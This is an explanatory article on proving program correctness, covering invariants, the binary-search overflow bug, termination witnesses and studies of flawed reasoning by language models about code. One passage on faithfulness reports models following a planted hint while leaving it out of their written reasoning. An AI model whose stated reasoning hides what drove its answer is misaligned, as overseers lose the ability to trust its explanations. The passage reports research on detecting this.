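# Plausible explanations and machine checks of program correctness

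## What it means to show that a program is correct

Programmers now ask language models whether code is correct (does what it should), whether a rewritten version does the same as the old one, or whether a program ever stops. A language model is a program trained on large bodies of text to continue a prompt with more text. The output contains a verdict, which is the bare answer ("correct", "equivalent", "does not terminate"), and usually an explanation, which is the prose supporting that verdict. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with software tools that let it open files, edit them and run programs.

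A program is correct only relative to a specification, a statement in prose or a formal language of what the program must do. *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, Meyer's tutorial on program proofs, specifies that a routine searching a sorted array for a value x must return a position where x appears, or zero if x is absent. If the customer wanted the first position and x appears more than once, code that meets this specification can still return the wrong position. A proof would not catch this mismatch. *tl;dr* (2024), an essay on AI and software engineering, points out that verification can show only that code and specification agree, and the specification may still miss what the client meant. Human programmers often use common sense to repair a loose specification, but Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, doubts that such loose requirements will be enough when a model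 generates the code from them.

### Equivalence, termination and loops

Two programs are equivalent when they give the same results on every permitted input. Take these two lines of Java, where the second shifts the binary digits of x one place to the right:

```
y = x / 2;
y = x >> 1;
```

Dividing an integer x by 2 and shifting it right by one bit are equivalent if x is never negative. They are not equivalent if x can be −3, because the division drops the fraction and gives −1, while the shift gives −2.

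Termination means that a program stops on every permitted input. A loop that subtracts 2 from n until n equals 0 stops after three passes if n starts at 6. If n starts at 3, it goes through 1, −1, −3 and so on without reaching 0, so the loop never stops.

```
while n != 0:
    n = n - 2
```

Loops cause most of the difficulty, since two lines can stand for a billion steps that nobody will follow one by one. The usual way round this is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, a survey of 21 algorithms, give the two things one has to show. The lines that set up the loop must make the condition true (initiation). And if the condition holds and the loop has not yet reached its exit, one more pass must leave it true (consecution). This is mathematical induction applied to code. Whenever the loop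 stops, the invariant and the exit condition then hold together, and the desired result has to follow from the pair. For example, with n zero or positive:

```
s = 0; i = 0
while i < n: i = i + 1; s = s + i
```

The invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. It holds at the start, when s and i are both 0. Each pass adds i + 1 to s, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the next i. When the loop exits, i is no longer below n, so i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2.

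All this holds only if the loop stops, which is why Furia and colleagues call it partial correctness. The usual proof of termination needs a quantity that shrinks on each pass: a whole number that goes down every time and cannot fall below zero. Such a number cannot shrink forever. In the summing loop n − i will do. In an even simpler loop, n itself will do:

```
while n > 0:
    n = n - 1
```

In the earlier loop that subtracts 2, n also shrinks on every pass, but nothing keeps it from dropping below zero, so the proof fails.

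### Binary search and a fluent argument for it

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half where the value cannot be, and repeating. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, printed the version that he had written for Java's standard library, here slightly condensed:

```
int binarySearch(int[] a, int key) {
    int low = 0;
    int high = a.length - 1;
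    while (low <= high) {
        int mid = (low + high) / 2;
        int midVal = a[mid];
        if (midVal < key)      low = mid + 1;
        else if (midVal > key) high = mid - 1;
        else return mid;       // key found
    }
    return -(low + 1);         // key not found
}
```

A good student, or a language model, might defend it as follows.

> The array is sorted, and the loop maintains the invariant that if key occurs in the array, it occurs at an index from low to high. This is true at the start, when low and high mark the two ends. On each pass, mid is the average of low and high, rounded down, so it lies between them and a[mid] is an element of the array. If that element is smaller than key, so is everything to its left, and setting low to mid + 1 discards only places where key cannot be. If it is larger, so is everything to its right, and setting high to mid − 1 is safe for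 the same reason. If it equals key, the method correctly returns its index. Any pass that does not return discards at least the position mid, so the number of remaining positions, high − low + 1, shrinks, and the loop must end. If the loop ends without finding key, no positions remain and key is absent.

The argument has an invariant, both halves of its proof and a shrinking quantity. It also contains a false statement. A Java int has 32 bits and holds whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds the upper limit the machine keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here amounts to subtracting 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. Let low be 1,500,000,000 and high 2,000,000,000:

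```
true sum:       3,500,000,000
after wrapping: 3,500,000,000 - 4,294,967,296 = -794,967,296
mid:            -794,967,296 / 2 = -397,483,648
```

No array has an element at a negative index. Java stops with an out-of-bounds error, and in C, as Bloch notes, the results are unpredictable. A search that starts from the whole of such an array goes wrong even before it reaches those values. With high at 2,000,000,000 and the key in the upper half, low becomes 1,000,000,001 after one pass, and the next sum already wraps. The smallest arrays at risk have just over 2^30 elements, about 1.07 billion. (Bloch's post has "2^30 or greater", but at exactly 2^30 the largest possible sum is 2^31 − 2, which still fits.)

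"Mid is the average of low and high" is a wrong step, meaning a statement in an explanation that is false of the code or does not follow from what precedes it. The sentences around it are fine, and several of them depend on it. The statement is true of mathematical integers. It is also true of this program if the specification permits only arrays of up to 2^30 elements, and the verdict "correct" is then right. For larger arrays, the code should compute low + (high − low) / 2 instead. The difference never exceeds high, so nothing overflows, and the example gives 1,750,000,000.

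### Twenty years in print

People made this error, and proved the faulty code correct, long before language models existed. Jon Bentley presented a binary search with a proof in his column *Programming Pearls* in 1983 and in the later book of that name, where he also tested it. He described the midpoint line as taking the average, but the line can overflow. Bloch had attended Bentley's first algorithms lecture at Carnegie Mellon, which taught students to mind the invariants, and his own Java version had the same bug. OpenJDK's *speed up java.util.Arrays.binarySearch() by 40% by using bit-shift vs. division* (2001), a user's proposal, replaced the division in that line with a shift but left the overflow in place. OpenJDK's *JDK 5045582* (2004), dated 11 May 2004, identified the bug. By Bloch's count, it had then been in the library for about nine years and in Bentley's book for two decades.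 Testing was unlikely to find it, because a proper test needs too much memory, as Buchholz warns in a comment in Java's own test for the repair.

Meyer recalls that Bentley, in his 1983 column, called the proof unfinished by some standards and asked how one would rule out run-time errors such as "word overflow". Nobody went back to fill this gap in the proof.

The C library's search function computed the midpoint the same way. In a bug thread on Sourceware, the site that hosts the GNU C library, a maintainer argued that the sum cannot overflow, because arrays of one-byte elements make no sense and larger elements never cause an overflow. The maintainer was right about larger elements, since memory runs out first, but the function's specification does not rule out one-byte elements. A reply gave a program with an array of 2,147,483,649 one-byte elements that makes the search hang on a machine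 with 32-bit sizes, because the midpoint wraps to the beginning of the array and the search keeps starting over. In March 2017 a contributor to the library's mailing list, archived by Sourceware (2017), was still quoting a blunter defence, that the sum "can never exceed" the number of elements, although it can reach nearly twice that number.

Bloch's post also contained an error. His first fix for C and C++ added two signed numbers and relied on the result of an overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined. A reader at Nokia pointed this out, and Bloch changed the line in 2008.

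### Certificates, and why no program can decide everything

Readers of an argument like the one for binary search must judge each step, and the history suggests that experts judge badly when a step looks familiar. A certificate is an object, such as a proof or a counterexample, that supports a verdict and that a program can check mechanically. A checker is ordinary software that accepts or rejects certificates by fixed rules. A model judge is a language model asked to assess code or another model's explanation, and its output is one more verdict. Any of these assessments can produce a false approval, which accepts a wrong program or claim, or a false alarm, which rejects a right one.

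The form of a certificate depends on the verdict. As Meyer stresses, a single input on which a program fails is enough to prove it incorrect. His first attempt at binary search never stops on the array [0, 0] when asked for the value 1, because the loop keeps setting its lower bound to the value it already has. But watching a program run cannot establish that it will run forever, so proving non-termination takes a witness, a certificate that describes a particular behaviour. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked models for a witness with every verdict of non-termination on a C program. Each witness was a graph containing a cycle, with program states as nodes and the steps between them as edges. A separate tool then tested whether the program could really go round that cycle.

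The certificate that a program is correct is a formal proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes formal verification as generating a machine-checkable proof that code meets its human-written specification, and adds that few projects use it because it takes much more human labour than programming does. Meyer used the proof tool AutoProof to check a binary search that had the repaired midpoint and included the invariant and the shrinking quantity in its text. AutoProof works on that text and never executes the program. It relies on Boogie, which relies on Z3, and a bug in any of the three tools could cause an invalid proof to be accepted. All three belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a passed check to be reliable.

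No program can take any code and any specification and always return the right verdict. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem covers every property that concerns what a program does, rather than how its text looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide such a property correctly for every program. The proof relies on the halting problem, Turing's result that no procedure can tell for every program and input whether the program stops. Suppose a procedure could recognise every program that squares numbers. For any program A and input i, we could write a new program that first runs A on i and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares numbers exactly if A stops on i, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem also applies to checking whether programs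 are equivalent, as Sultan and colleagues note. People can still settle whether particular programs are correct, and a tool that may answer "unknown" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer. The theorem also doesn't prevent a machine from checking a proof that someone has already found. A checker tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, and this always comes to an end because the proof is finite.

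### Two separate faults of an explanation

Comparing an explanation with the code can reveal a wrong step, but it cannot reveal that the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what led the model to its verdict. Suppose a model judges the binary search correct because of the comment above it, "in production since 2009", and then writes out the invariant argument. If the midpoint line is the repaired one, every sentence of the explanation is true, but the explanation is still unfaithful because it omits the comment.

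*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) infers from this that even an objectively correct explanation may be unfaithful, because the model may have reached the same conclusion another way. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers planted a hint at the answer in the prompt, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect, as when a model relies on the wrong step "mid is the average" and reports that it did.

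Finding a wrong step in an explanation requires the code, the specification and enough knowledge of the machine. Reading the explanation won't reveal whether it is unfaithful, because that depends on how the model reached its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) argues that a chain of mutually consistent steps looks the same whether the model reasoned through it or composed it afterwards. The paper's remedy is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes.

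Which fault matters more depends on what the reader wants to know. A valid argument, or a proof that passes a checker, settles whether this one program is safe to use, whatever prompted the model to write it. But a reader who wants to trust the model's verdict on the next program also needs to know what prompted the argument, because that program may have the same reassuring comment above a midpoint calculation that overflows.

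## The kinds of wrong step found in explanations of code

The false statement about the midpoint in binary search is only one kind of wrong step. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors in a coding agent's answers into false assumptions about what the code does, missed cases, and unwarranted assumptions about library functions. The paper is mainly about translating explanations into logical facts that software can check, but the errors are worth studying in their own right, and the examples are short enough to check by hand.

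### False statements about what the code does

C and C++ store a string as its characters followed by a byte with the value 0, the terminator. The function strlen counts the characters before the terminator. The following C++ function, simplified here and with its for loop rewritten as a while loop, looks for a character in a string from a given position onwards:

```
find(char *str, char goal, unsigned start) {
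    unsigned len = strlen(str), i = start;
    while (str[i] != 0 && i < len) {
        if (str[i] == goal) return i;
        i++;
    }
    return NOT_FOUND;
}
```

Sistla and colleagues told the agent to assume that str is not null and has a terminator, and asked whether the access str[i] is safe. In several runs with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agent answered "safe". It described each half of the loop condition correctly, but then stated that i < len keeps i from exceeding the length of the string, so every access falls inside the string or on its terminator.

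Let str be "cat" and start be 10:

```
len             3     (positions 0 to 3 exist; the terminator is at 3)
i               10
str[10] != 0    reads a byte seven places past the terminator
10 < 3          false, so the loop would end here
```

The operator && evaluates its left side first, and its right side only if the left side is true. So the test that ought to protect the read comes after it. On later passes this does no harm, because the previous pass has already established i < len before i goes up by one. The statement fails only on the first pass, and only if start is greater than len. (Sistla and colleagues put the limit at start ≥ len, but at start = len the loop reads only the terminator, which belongs to the string.)

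Running the function will probably not expose the bug. Whatever the stray byte holds, the loop ends at once and the function correctly reports that it found nothing. The function crashes only if the byte's address lies outside the memory that the program may read.

In other runs, the agent answered the same question correctly. It worked through what happens when `i` equals `len` and concluded that the access is safe "as long as `start` is a valid starting index".

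The researchers also swapped the two conditions so that i < len comes first, which removes the bug, and asked the agent whether the old and new versions are equivalent. It answered that they are. Its explanation correctly described how && skips its right side, but it considered only what happens when i climbs to len, and concluded that both loops cover the positions from start to len − 1. With start at 10 and len at 3, there are no such positions. Sistla and colleagues count the versions as different because the old one can read outside the string. How serious the agent's error is depends on the specification, since the two versions return the same result whenever that read doesn't crash.

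### Missed cases

The second example, also lightly rewritten, is shorter still:

```
char foo(char *x, int index, int len) {
    char result = 0;
    if (index < len) result = x[index];
    return result;
}
```

The question was whether x[index] is safe, given that len is the size of the buffer x. In one run, the agent argued that the test index < len prevents any access outside the buffer. But an index of −1 passes the test for a buffer of 10 bytes, and the function then reads the byte before the buffer. The function also never checks whether x is null, so a null pointer would make the access unsafe. In another run, the agent listed both problems.

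Most of the faulty explanation is true. The function does compare index with len, and it does return 0 when index is too large. The error is treating "less than len" as if it meant "within bounds". To find it, a reader has to ask which values of index the explanation has not mentioned.

### Guesses from names and comments

The third example asks about two versions of a condition that guards the same block of code:

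```
if (session_input.has_value())  { ... }    // version 1
if (!IsEmpty(session_input))    { ... }    // version 2
```

The agent judged them equivalent. It had not seen either function, and argued from C++ conventions that a function called has_value and one called IsEmpty are "designed to be logical opposites". The researchers then supplied the definitions:

```
has_value():        return this->has_data;
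IsEmpty(message):   return message.ByteSizeLong() == 0;
```

One function returns a flag and the other tests a size in bytes. If an object has the flag set and a size of zero, version 1 runs the block and version 2 skips it. The agent still judged the versions equivalent. It paraphrased both conditions as "the session has data", which is what the names suggest, and mentioned neither the flag nor the byte count. Because the definitions were now in the prompt, the mistake had changed from a guess about unseen code to a false statement about code the agent had been given, so the boundary between these kinds of error isn't sharp.

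An agent may also guess at what the code around a function does. In another pair of programs, one version set the size of a cache before checking whether its array was null, and the other set it afterwards. If the array is null, the function returns early and the two versions leave the size set to different values. The agent called them equivalent because it assumed the calling code would handle the difference.

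Comments can have the same effect as names. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example with a use-after-free, a bug in which a program uses memory that it has already released. In condensed form:

```
cache_remove(cache, key) { /* removes key from index only */ }

evict_entry(cache, key) {
    e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
    if (!e) return;
    cache_remove(cache, key);     /* removes entry e */
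    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
        audit_log(key, e->name);
    }
}
```

The bug is that the last call uses e->name after the two calls to free. The model's verdict of a use-after-free was correct, but its explanation was that cache_remove frees e and that the error is the use of e->refs on the next line. This explanation follows the outdated comment beside the call, although cache_remove, defined above, frees nothing. A programmer who fixed the code based on this explanation would leave the bug in place.

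An experiment in *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models depend on such surface features quite generally. The researchers rewrote 100 small test programs without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. They then scored ten models on finding the true cause of a vulnerability, using a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named causes. The average score fell from 53 to 27 out of 100. The average drop was about half as large when the prompt also named the type of vulnerability to look for. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of renaming from that of the other changes.

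### What researchers found when they labelled explanations

The most detailed labels come from execution prediction, where a model has to work out what a program returns without running it. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini (listed in its tables as GPT-4o) on 427 Python programs from two collections of programming exercises. Each program had twelve inputs, of which five were ordinary, five were at the limits of what the program permits and two were invalid. The models answered wrongly in 1,716 of 20,496 cases (about 8 per cent). They made 503 errors on the ordinary inputs and 921 on the same number of inputs at the limits.

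Three of the researchers independently read the working behind the wrong answers. They marked the first program statement where the working departed from the real execution, and noted why. Three colleagues then reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. The table adds up their counts for the four models on ordinary and limiting inputs.

| Kind of error | Cases | Example |
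|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | computing 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | giving eleven passes to a loop over range(-11, 0, -1), which has none |
| Misreported output | 116 | reaching "aaayyyaba" and then reporting "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | leaving out updates inside a loop |
| Missing verification | 99 | accepting 2639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misread input | 97 | mistaking the length of an input string |
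| Control flow | 89 | recording the false comparison s[9] == s[8] as true |
| Built-in functions | 55 | giving a wrong value for an MD5 hash |
| Invented results | 34 | reporting a time-limit error for a slow program that does finish |

Nearly half of the errors are slips in calculation. The classification by Sistla and colleagues has no separate category for these, or for answers that contradict the working before them. About half of the first errors (746) occurred at plain assignments and arithmetic, rather than at the loops and branches where a reader would probably look first. Abdollahi and colleagues labelled only the working that ended in a wrong answer, so their study doesn't measure how often a right answer came with a wrong step, and the 8 per cent is better read as a minimum.

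Explaining a known bug is easier than finding one. Sistla and colleagues gave their agent 20 bugs in which a program uses a variable before setting it. A sanitizer, a tool that checks a running program for memory errors, had already detected all of them. The agent explained each bug five times, and a human expert who compared the explanations with the code and the error message judged 88 of the 100 valid. On 20 questions about equivalence, where no tool had determined the answer in advance, the agent got eight wrong.

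The shares are much higher when a model has to find the vulnerability itself. Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities, each in its faulty and its repaired version. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and each was given two prompts, for a total of 4,560 outputs. GPT-5 compared the cause named in each output with a reference diagnosis and found a mismatch in 2,846 of them, or 62 per cent. Most of these outputs also had a wrong verdict, but GPT-5 found a mismatch in 30 per cent of the outputs with a right verdict too. The researchers checked this labelling by coding 400 outputs by hand, and found that GPT-5 was wrong on 9 per cent of the mismatches and 1.5 per cent of the matches. GPT-5 compared only the causes, so an explanation that named the right cause but made a false statement on the way to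 it still counted as a match.

Lu and colleagues identified twelve kinds of failure in the faulty explanations from the hand-coded sample. In every model, the most common were misreadings of the code and logical errors, especially arguments that ignored contrary evidence such as an existing check. Invented variables and function calls were less frequent. In one example, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to sprintf. The actual flaw was a call to strncpy that reads past the end of its source, and the model described this call as "good practice". That description is plausible because strncpy takes a limit on how much it copies. The limit can protect the destination, but it doesn't guarantee that the source is that long.

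Hu and colleagues tested the newest models in these studies. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 the faulty and repaired versions of 64 functions with use-after-free bugs, and two security experts audited every response. The share of responses that relied on claims about other functions or project conventions that could not be confirmed from the supplied code ranged from 19 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 34 per cent for Sonnet 5. Such claims may be true, so these percentages are not rates of false statements. The paper's abstract says that about 60 per cent of correct verdicts relied on fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the table of audit results doesn't show where this much higher figure comes from.

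In a larger test, six models, again including Sonnet 5, each filled in roughly 1,600 forms, one per function, recording which memory the code allocates, releases and uses. Software compared most of the entries with the code. Depending on the model, between 23 and 47 per cent of the forms contained a change of state that the software rejected, such as memory marked as released by a call that doesn't release it. Between 47 and 59 per cent had errors in the list of relevant variables and operations. These errors include omissions, some of which may not matter to the argument.

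Counts of wrong steps also depend heavily on who labels them. Hu and colleagues asked three models to list every flaw they could find in the same 3,000 forms. GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large each reported about 10,000 flaws, and DeepSeek-V3 reported about 21,000. I therefore trust the kinds of error in these studies more than the exact percentages. None of the studies had people check every step of a representative set of explanations, including explanations that reached right answers.

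### Why true steps hide a wrong one

Many of these false statements would be true in a slightly different situation. For example, the test i < len does protect every read except the first, and functions called has_value and IsEmpty often are opposites. A reader who tries such a statement on a typical case will find it confirmed, and needs an unusual case to refute it. Looking for invented names won't help much either if, as Lu and colleagues found, models misread existing code more often than they invent code.

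The steps after an error can also be valid inferences. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that is not specifically about code, describes a recurring pattern in which later steps build on an early mistake but remain coherent with one another. In the sum in the table, for example, Gemini computed 9 instead of 8 and carried the wrong value into later terms of the sequence. Someone who checks only whether each line follows from the one before will find a single bad line, possibly in a very long text, and everything after it will seem to fit.

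A missed case is harder still to find, since there may be no false sentence in the explanation. Hu and colleagues planted errors in completed forms and had models look for them. GPT-4.1 noticed at least 86 per cent of the errors when the verdict had been reversed so that it contradicted the rest of the form. It noticed only 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the type of bug, when a step had been added to or removed from the record of what happens to memory, or one of the record's references had been broken. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to fluent text hiding the gap. That can't be the full explanation, because Mistral Large found nearly all the planted errors of both sorts. The readers tested were also models, and people may do better or worse.

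An explanation with one wrong step may contain others. Lu and colleagues often found several errors in one explanation, for example a misread branch that supported a false claim about the cause. Abdollahi and colleagues took 439 wrong answers that they had traced to a miscalculation, gave the model the correct value and let it continue from there. In 181 cases the answer was still wrong, sometimes because the model made a new mistake.

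Specialists overlook wrong steps as well. In the explanation of x[index] that Sistla and colleagues print as their correct example, the warnings about the null pointer and the negative index are right. But the explanation also includes a wrong warning that if len is negative and index is not, the test index < len will be true and the function will read outside the buffer. If len is −5 and index is 0, the test is false because 0 is not less than −5, and the function safely returns 0.

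## Correct verdicts without a valid argument

A model can be right about a program without being able to show why, and a test that scores only verdicts won't detect this. Termination is useful for testing both abilities because when a model says a program does not terminate, software can check its witness, the evidence that the program can run forever. Sultan and colleagues asked models for both the verdict and the witness. The best models recognised nearly all the programs that can run forever, but gave a valid witness for fewer than half of them.

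### The termination task

The 2,328 C programs come from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools. About 66 per cent stop on every permitted input, and the rest run forever on at least one. A special function stands for an arbitrary input, so the verdict has to hold for every value it might return. Sultan and colleagues gave the same prompt to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and CWM, a model that Meta trained partly on recorded runs of Python programs. The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown".

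One of the shorter programs, slightly simplified, shows what a witness has to contain:

```
int i = any integer;
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5) i = i + 1;
}
```

If i starts at −3, it climbs through −2 and −1 to 0, and the loop ends. If it starts at −7, it climbs only to −5, where the test inside the loop skips the addition. Since −5 is below 0, the loop never ends. So the program runs forever exactly when i starts at −5 or lower.

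The competition calls the graph that serves as a witness a witness automaton. Each of its edges carries a line of code. A valid one for this program looks roughly like this:

```
start      --[ i = any integer ]-->                loop head
loop head  --[ i < 0 is true ]-->                  loop body
loop body  --[ end of body, without i = i + 1 ]--> loop head
```

The witness doesn't have to include a starting value. UAutomizer, the tool that checked the witnesses, follows the program along the edges and uses a solver for logical formulas to decide whether a real execution could repeat the cycle forever. In this case, an execution with i at −5 can repeat it forever.

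CWM gave the right verdict on this program, but in one of its ten attempts it produced an invalid witness, whose last edge had the line i = i + 1. An execution that adds 1 on every pass must eventually reach −5, where it skips the addition, or 0, where the loop ends, so no execution can follow the witness's cycle forever. In another attempt, CWM produced a valid witness.

### How the competition awards points

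| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Wrongly answering "terminates" carries the heaviest penalty, since people might then deploy software that hangs. Under these rules, a model gains from answering "terminates" only if it is right more than 32 times in 34, or about 94 per cent of the time. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same if every witness is valid, but it rises to more than 97 per cent if only 41 per cent of witnesses are.

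A verdict of "terminates" needed no certificate, so the models never had to name a quantity that shrinks on every pass. For about two thirds of the programs, the study therefore measures only whether the verdict was right. This makes the total score a poor guide to whether a model can justify its verdicts. If every program counted equally, a model with perfect verdicts and no valid witnesses would still earn 79 per cent of the available points. The real score weights four groups of programs equally, so the actual figure would differ somewhat. GPT-5's single answers scored 3,211 out of a possible 4,079, just below the 3,334 that UAutomizer earned in competition, and the model overtook UAutomizer when ten answers had to agree.

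### Verdicts compared with witnesses

The table gives each model's F1 score on the non-terminating programs, followed by the share of its correct "does not terminate" verdicts that had a valid witness. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the non-terminating programs and most of its "does not terminate" verdicts are correct.

| Model | F1, non-terminating programs | Correct verdicts with a valid witness |
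|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 27.3% |

Out of every 100 non-terminating programs, GPT-5 recognised about 98 and gave a valid witness for about 41. The models rank differently in the two columns. GPT-4o had by far the worst verdicts, partly because it answered "unknown" a quarter of the time, but when it recognised a non-terminating program, it gave a valid witness slightly more often than Qwen3-32B did.

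The programs and their expected verdicts are public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues argue that the failed witnesses point to incomplete reasoning rather than retrieval. That argument is weak, because a model that had memorised a published verdict would also give the right verdict and fail to produce a witness. Better evidence comes from a separate set of programs, where renaming functions and variables did not lower the models' accuracy.

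### Do the models lack the argument?

The simplest interpretation of these results is that the models can detect that a program will run forever but cannot explain why. Some of the evidence supports this. GPT-5 made no formatting errors in its witnesses, and Claude made them only about 5 per cent of the time. Most rejected witnesses were well-formed graphs whose content UAutomizer did not accept.

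One wrong edge invalidates a graph, even if the model can argue correctly about the loop. One of CWM's graphs for the program above was wrong, but CWM wrote a correct argument when a different prompt asked only for the inputs that cause the trouble. It said that any start below −5 climbs in steps of 1, so it cannot skip −5, and stays there once it arrives.

Sultan and colleagues tested this more systematically with what they call a divergence precondition, a logical formula describing the inputs on which a program runs forever. The formula is sound if the program runs forever on every input it covers, and complete if it covers every input on which the program runs forever. For the loop above, "i = −5" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out −6 and all lower values. The formula "i < 0" is complete but unsound, because it includes −3. Only "i ≤ −5", or an equivalent formula, is both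 sound and complete.

The researchers took 40 short non-terminating programs with at most two inputs. One person wrote the exact formula for each, and four others independently did the same for parts of the set and agreed every time. A model's answer counted only if Z3 could prove that it matched the human formula on every input. Claude gave the exact condition in 87 per cent of its attempts and a valid automaton in 80 per cent. For CWM the figures were 82 and 75 per cent, and for Qwen3-32B they were 85 and 77 per cent.

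The format therefore explains part of the gap. With three attempts per program, all three models reached 94 to 96 per cent for the formula but only 83 per cent for the automaton. This shared limit suggests that a few of the programs are hard to express as a graph or hard for UAutomizer to confirm, although the paper doesn't list them.

The two tasks can also separate in the other direction:

```
while (i >= -5 && i <= 5) {
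    if (i > 0) i = i - 1;
    if (i < 0) i = i + 1;
}
```

For any starting value of i from −5 to 5, the program moves i to 0 and loops there forever. CWM gave a valid automaton for this program, with a cycle at i = 0, but its formula for the inputs that lead to this cycle was also "i = 0", which leaves out ten of the eleven starting values.

However, format can't explain most of the gap. Claude produced valid automata for 80 per cent of the short programs but for only 40 per cent of all the non-terminating programs in the competition, a much larger difference than the seven points between the two formats. The programs for which GPT-5 gave a valid witness averaged about 4,900 tokens (the word fragments that models read), while those where its verdict was right but its witness failed averaged about 10,400. On the long programs, either GPT-5 lost track of the cycle or UAutomizer could not confirm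 a good witness. The study cannot separate these explanations because it used only one validator. The competition uses several and accepts a witness if any of them confirms it, so the true share of valid witnesses may be higher than 41 per cent.

The results for the formulas also somewhat overstate the models' ability. The prompt told the models that the program does not always terminate, so they didn't have to work that out themselves. The programs were easy too. On 40 further programs with products and squares, Claude's share of exact answers fell to 77 per cent, mostly because it overlooked checks before the loop or covered only some of the inputs.

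Even an exact formula isn't a certificate. Z3 checked the models' formulas against human answers, not against the programs. A new program has no human answer to compare with, and someone would still have to prove that the program runs forever on the inputs the formula describes. The experiment therefore shows that models can often determine more about a short loop than is in their automata. It is still unclear whether they have a valid argument for the long programs.

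### Right outputs and wrong steps

Execution prediction allows a similar comparison, because software can record every value that a program computes. A solution can contain incorrect steps and still reach the right answer. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a solution that lists the permutations of "hrf" incorrectly in its second step but still arrives at the correct output.

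Early benchmarks could not detect when a model reached a correct answer without a valid argument. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, name CRUXEval as their main precedent. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. A model has to predict the output from the input or the input from the output, and its score does not depend on the steps in between.

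*Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) added questions about the steps of execution. In its benchmark, REval, models must say whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has after it, which line runs next, and what the program finally returns. Each answer relies on knowledge needed for the one before. For example, the next line often depends on the value of a variable, so a model that names the right line after getting the value wrong has probably not followed the program. The models tested, now more than two years old, averaged 44.4 per cent on the questions about execution, but only 10.3 on a score for keeping the whole sequence consistent. All the open models scored below 20 on consistency.

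Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, found a similar gap in a newer model, GPT-5. They used 60 programming problems, each solved by several equivalent programs, and wrote 243 questions about values inside loops and branches. When GPT-5 answered directly, it predicted every output of every program for about 85 per cent of the problems, which rules out luck, but it answered only 19 per cent of the questions about intermediate values correctly. They call this "superficial execution".

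When the researchers asked GPT-5 to reason step by step, its score on the intermediate questions rose to 65 per cent, so much of the original gap came from how they had asked. They had also deliberately chosen hard questions, favouring ones that combine several demands, such as following a running total through nested conditions, whereas the final output may be a single number. It is harder to explain in this way why models generally predicted outputs best for programs written by models of their own family, even though other models' versions do the same thing.

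Chen, Bucur and colleagues tested the newest models in this line of work, using 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs. For each case, they asked the models for the program's output on two inputs, one that gives a short run and one that gives a long run. They also asked for the values of selected variables at two points in the long run, one inside a loop and one just after it. The models had no tools and could not execute code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each model's reasoning set to high.

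| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

These percentages imply a minimum number of cases in which a model predicted the output correctly but got the values wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the long output correctly in 308 cases and the values after the loop in 254, so the minimum is 54. For Qwen3.8-27B, it is 119 of 177 correct outputs, or about two thirds.

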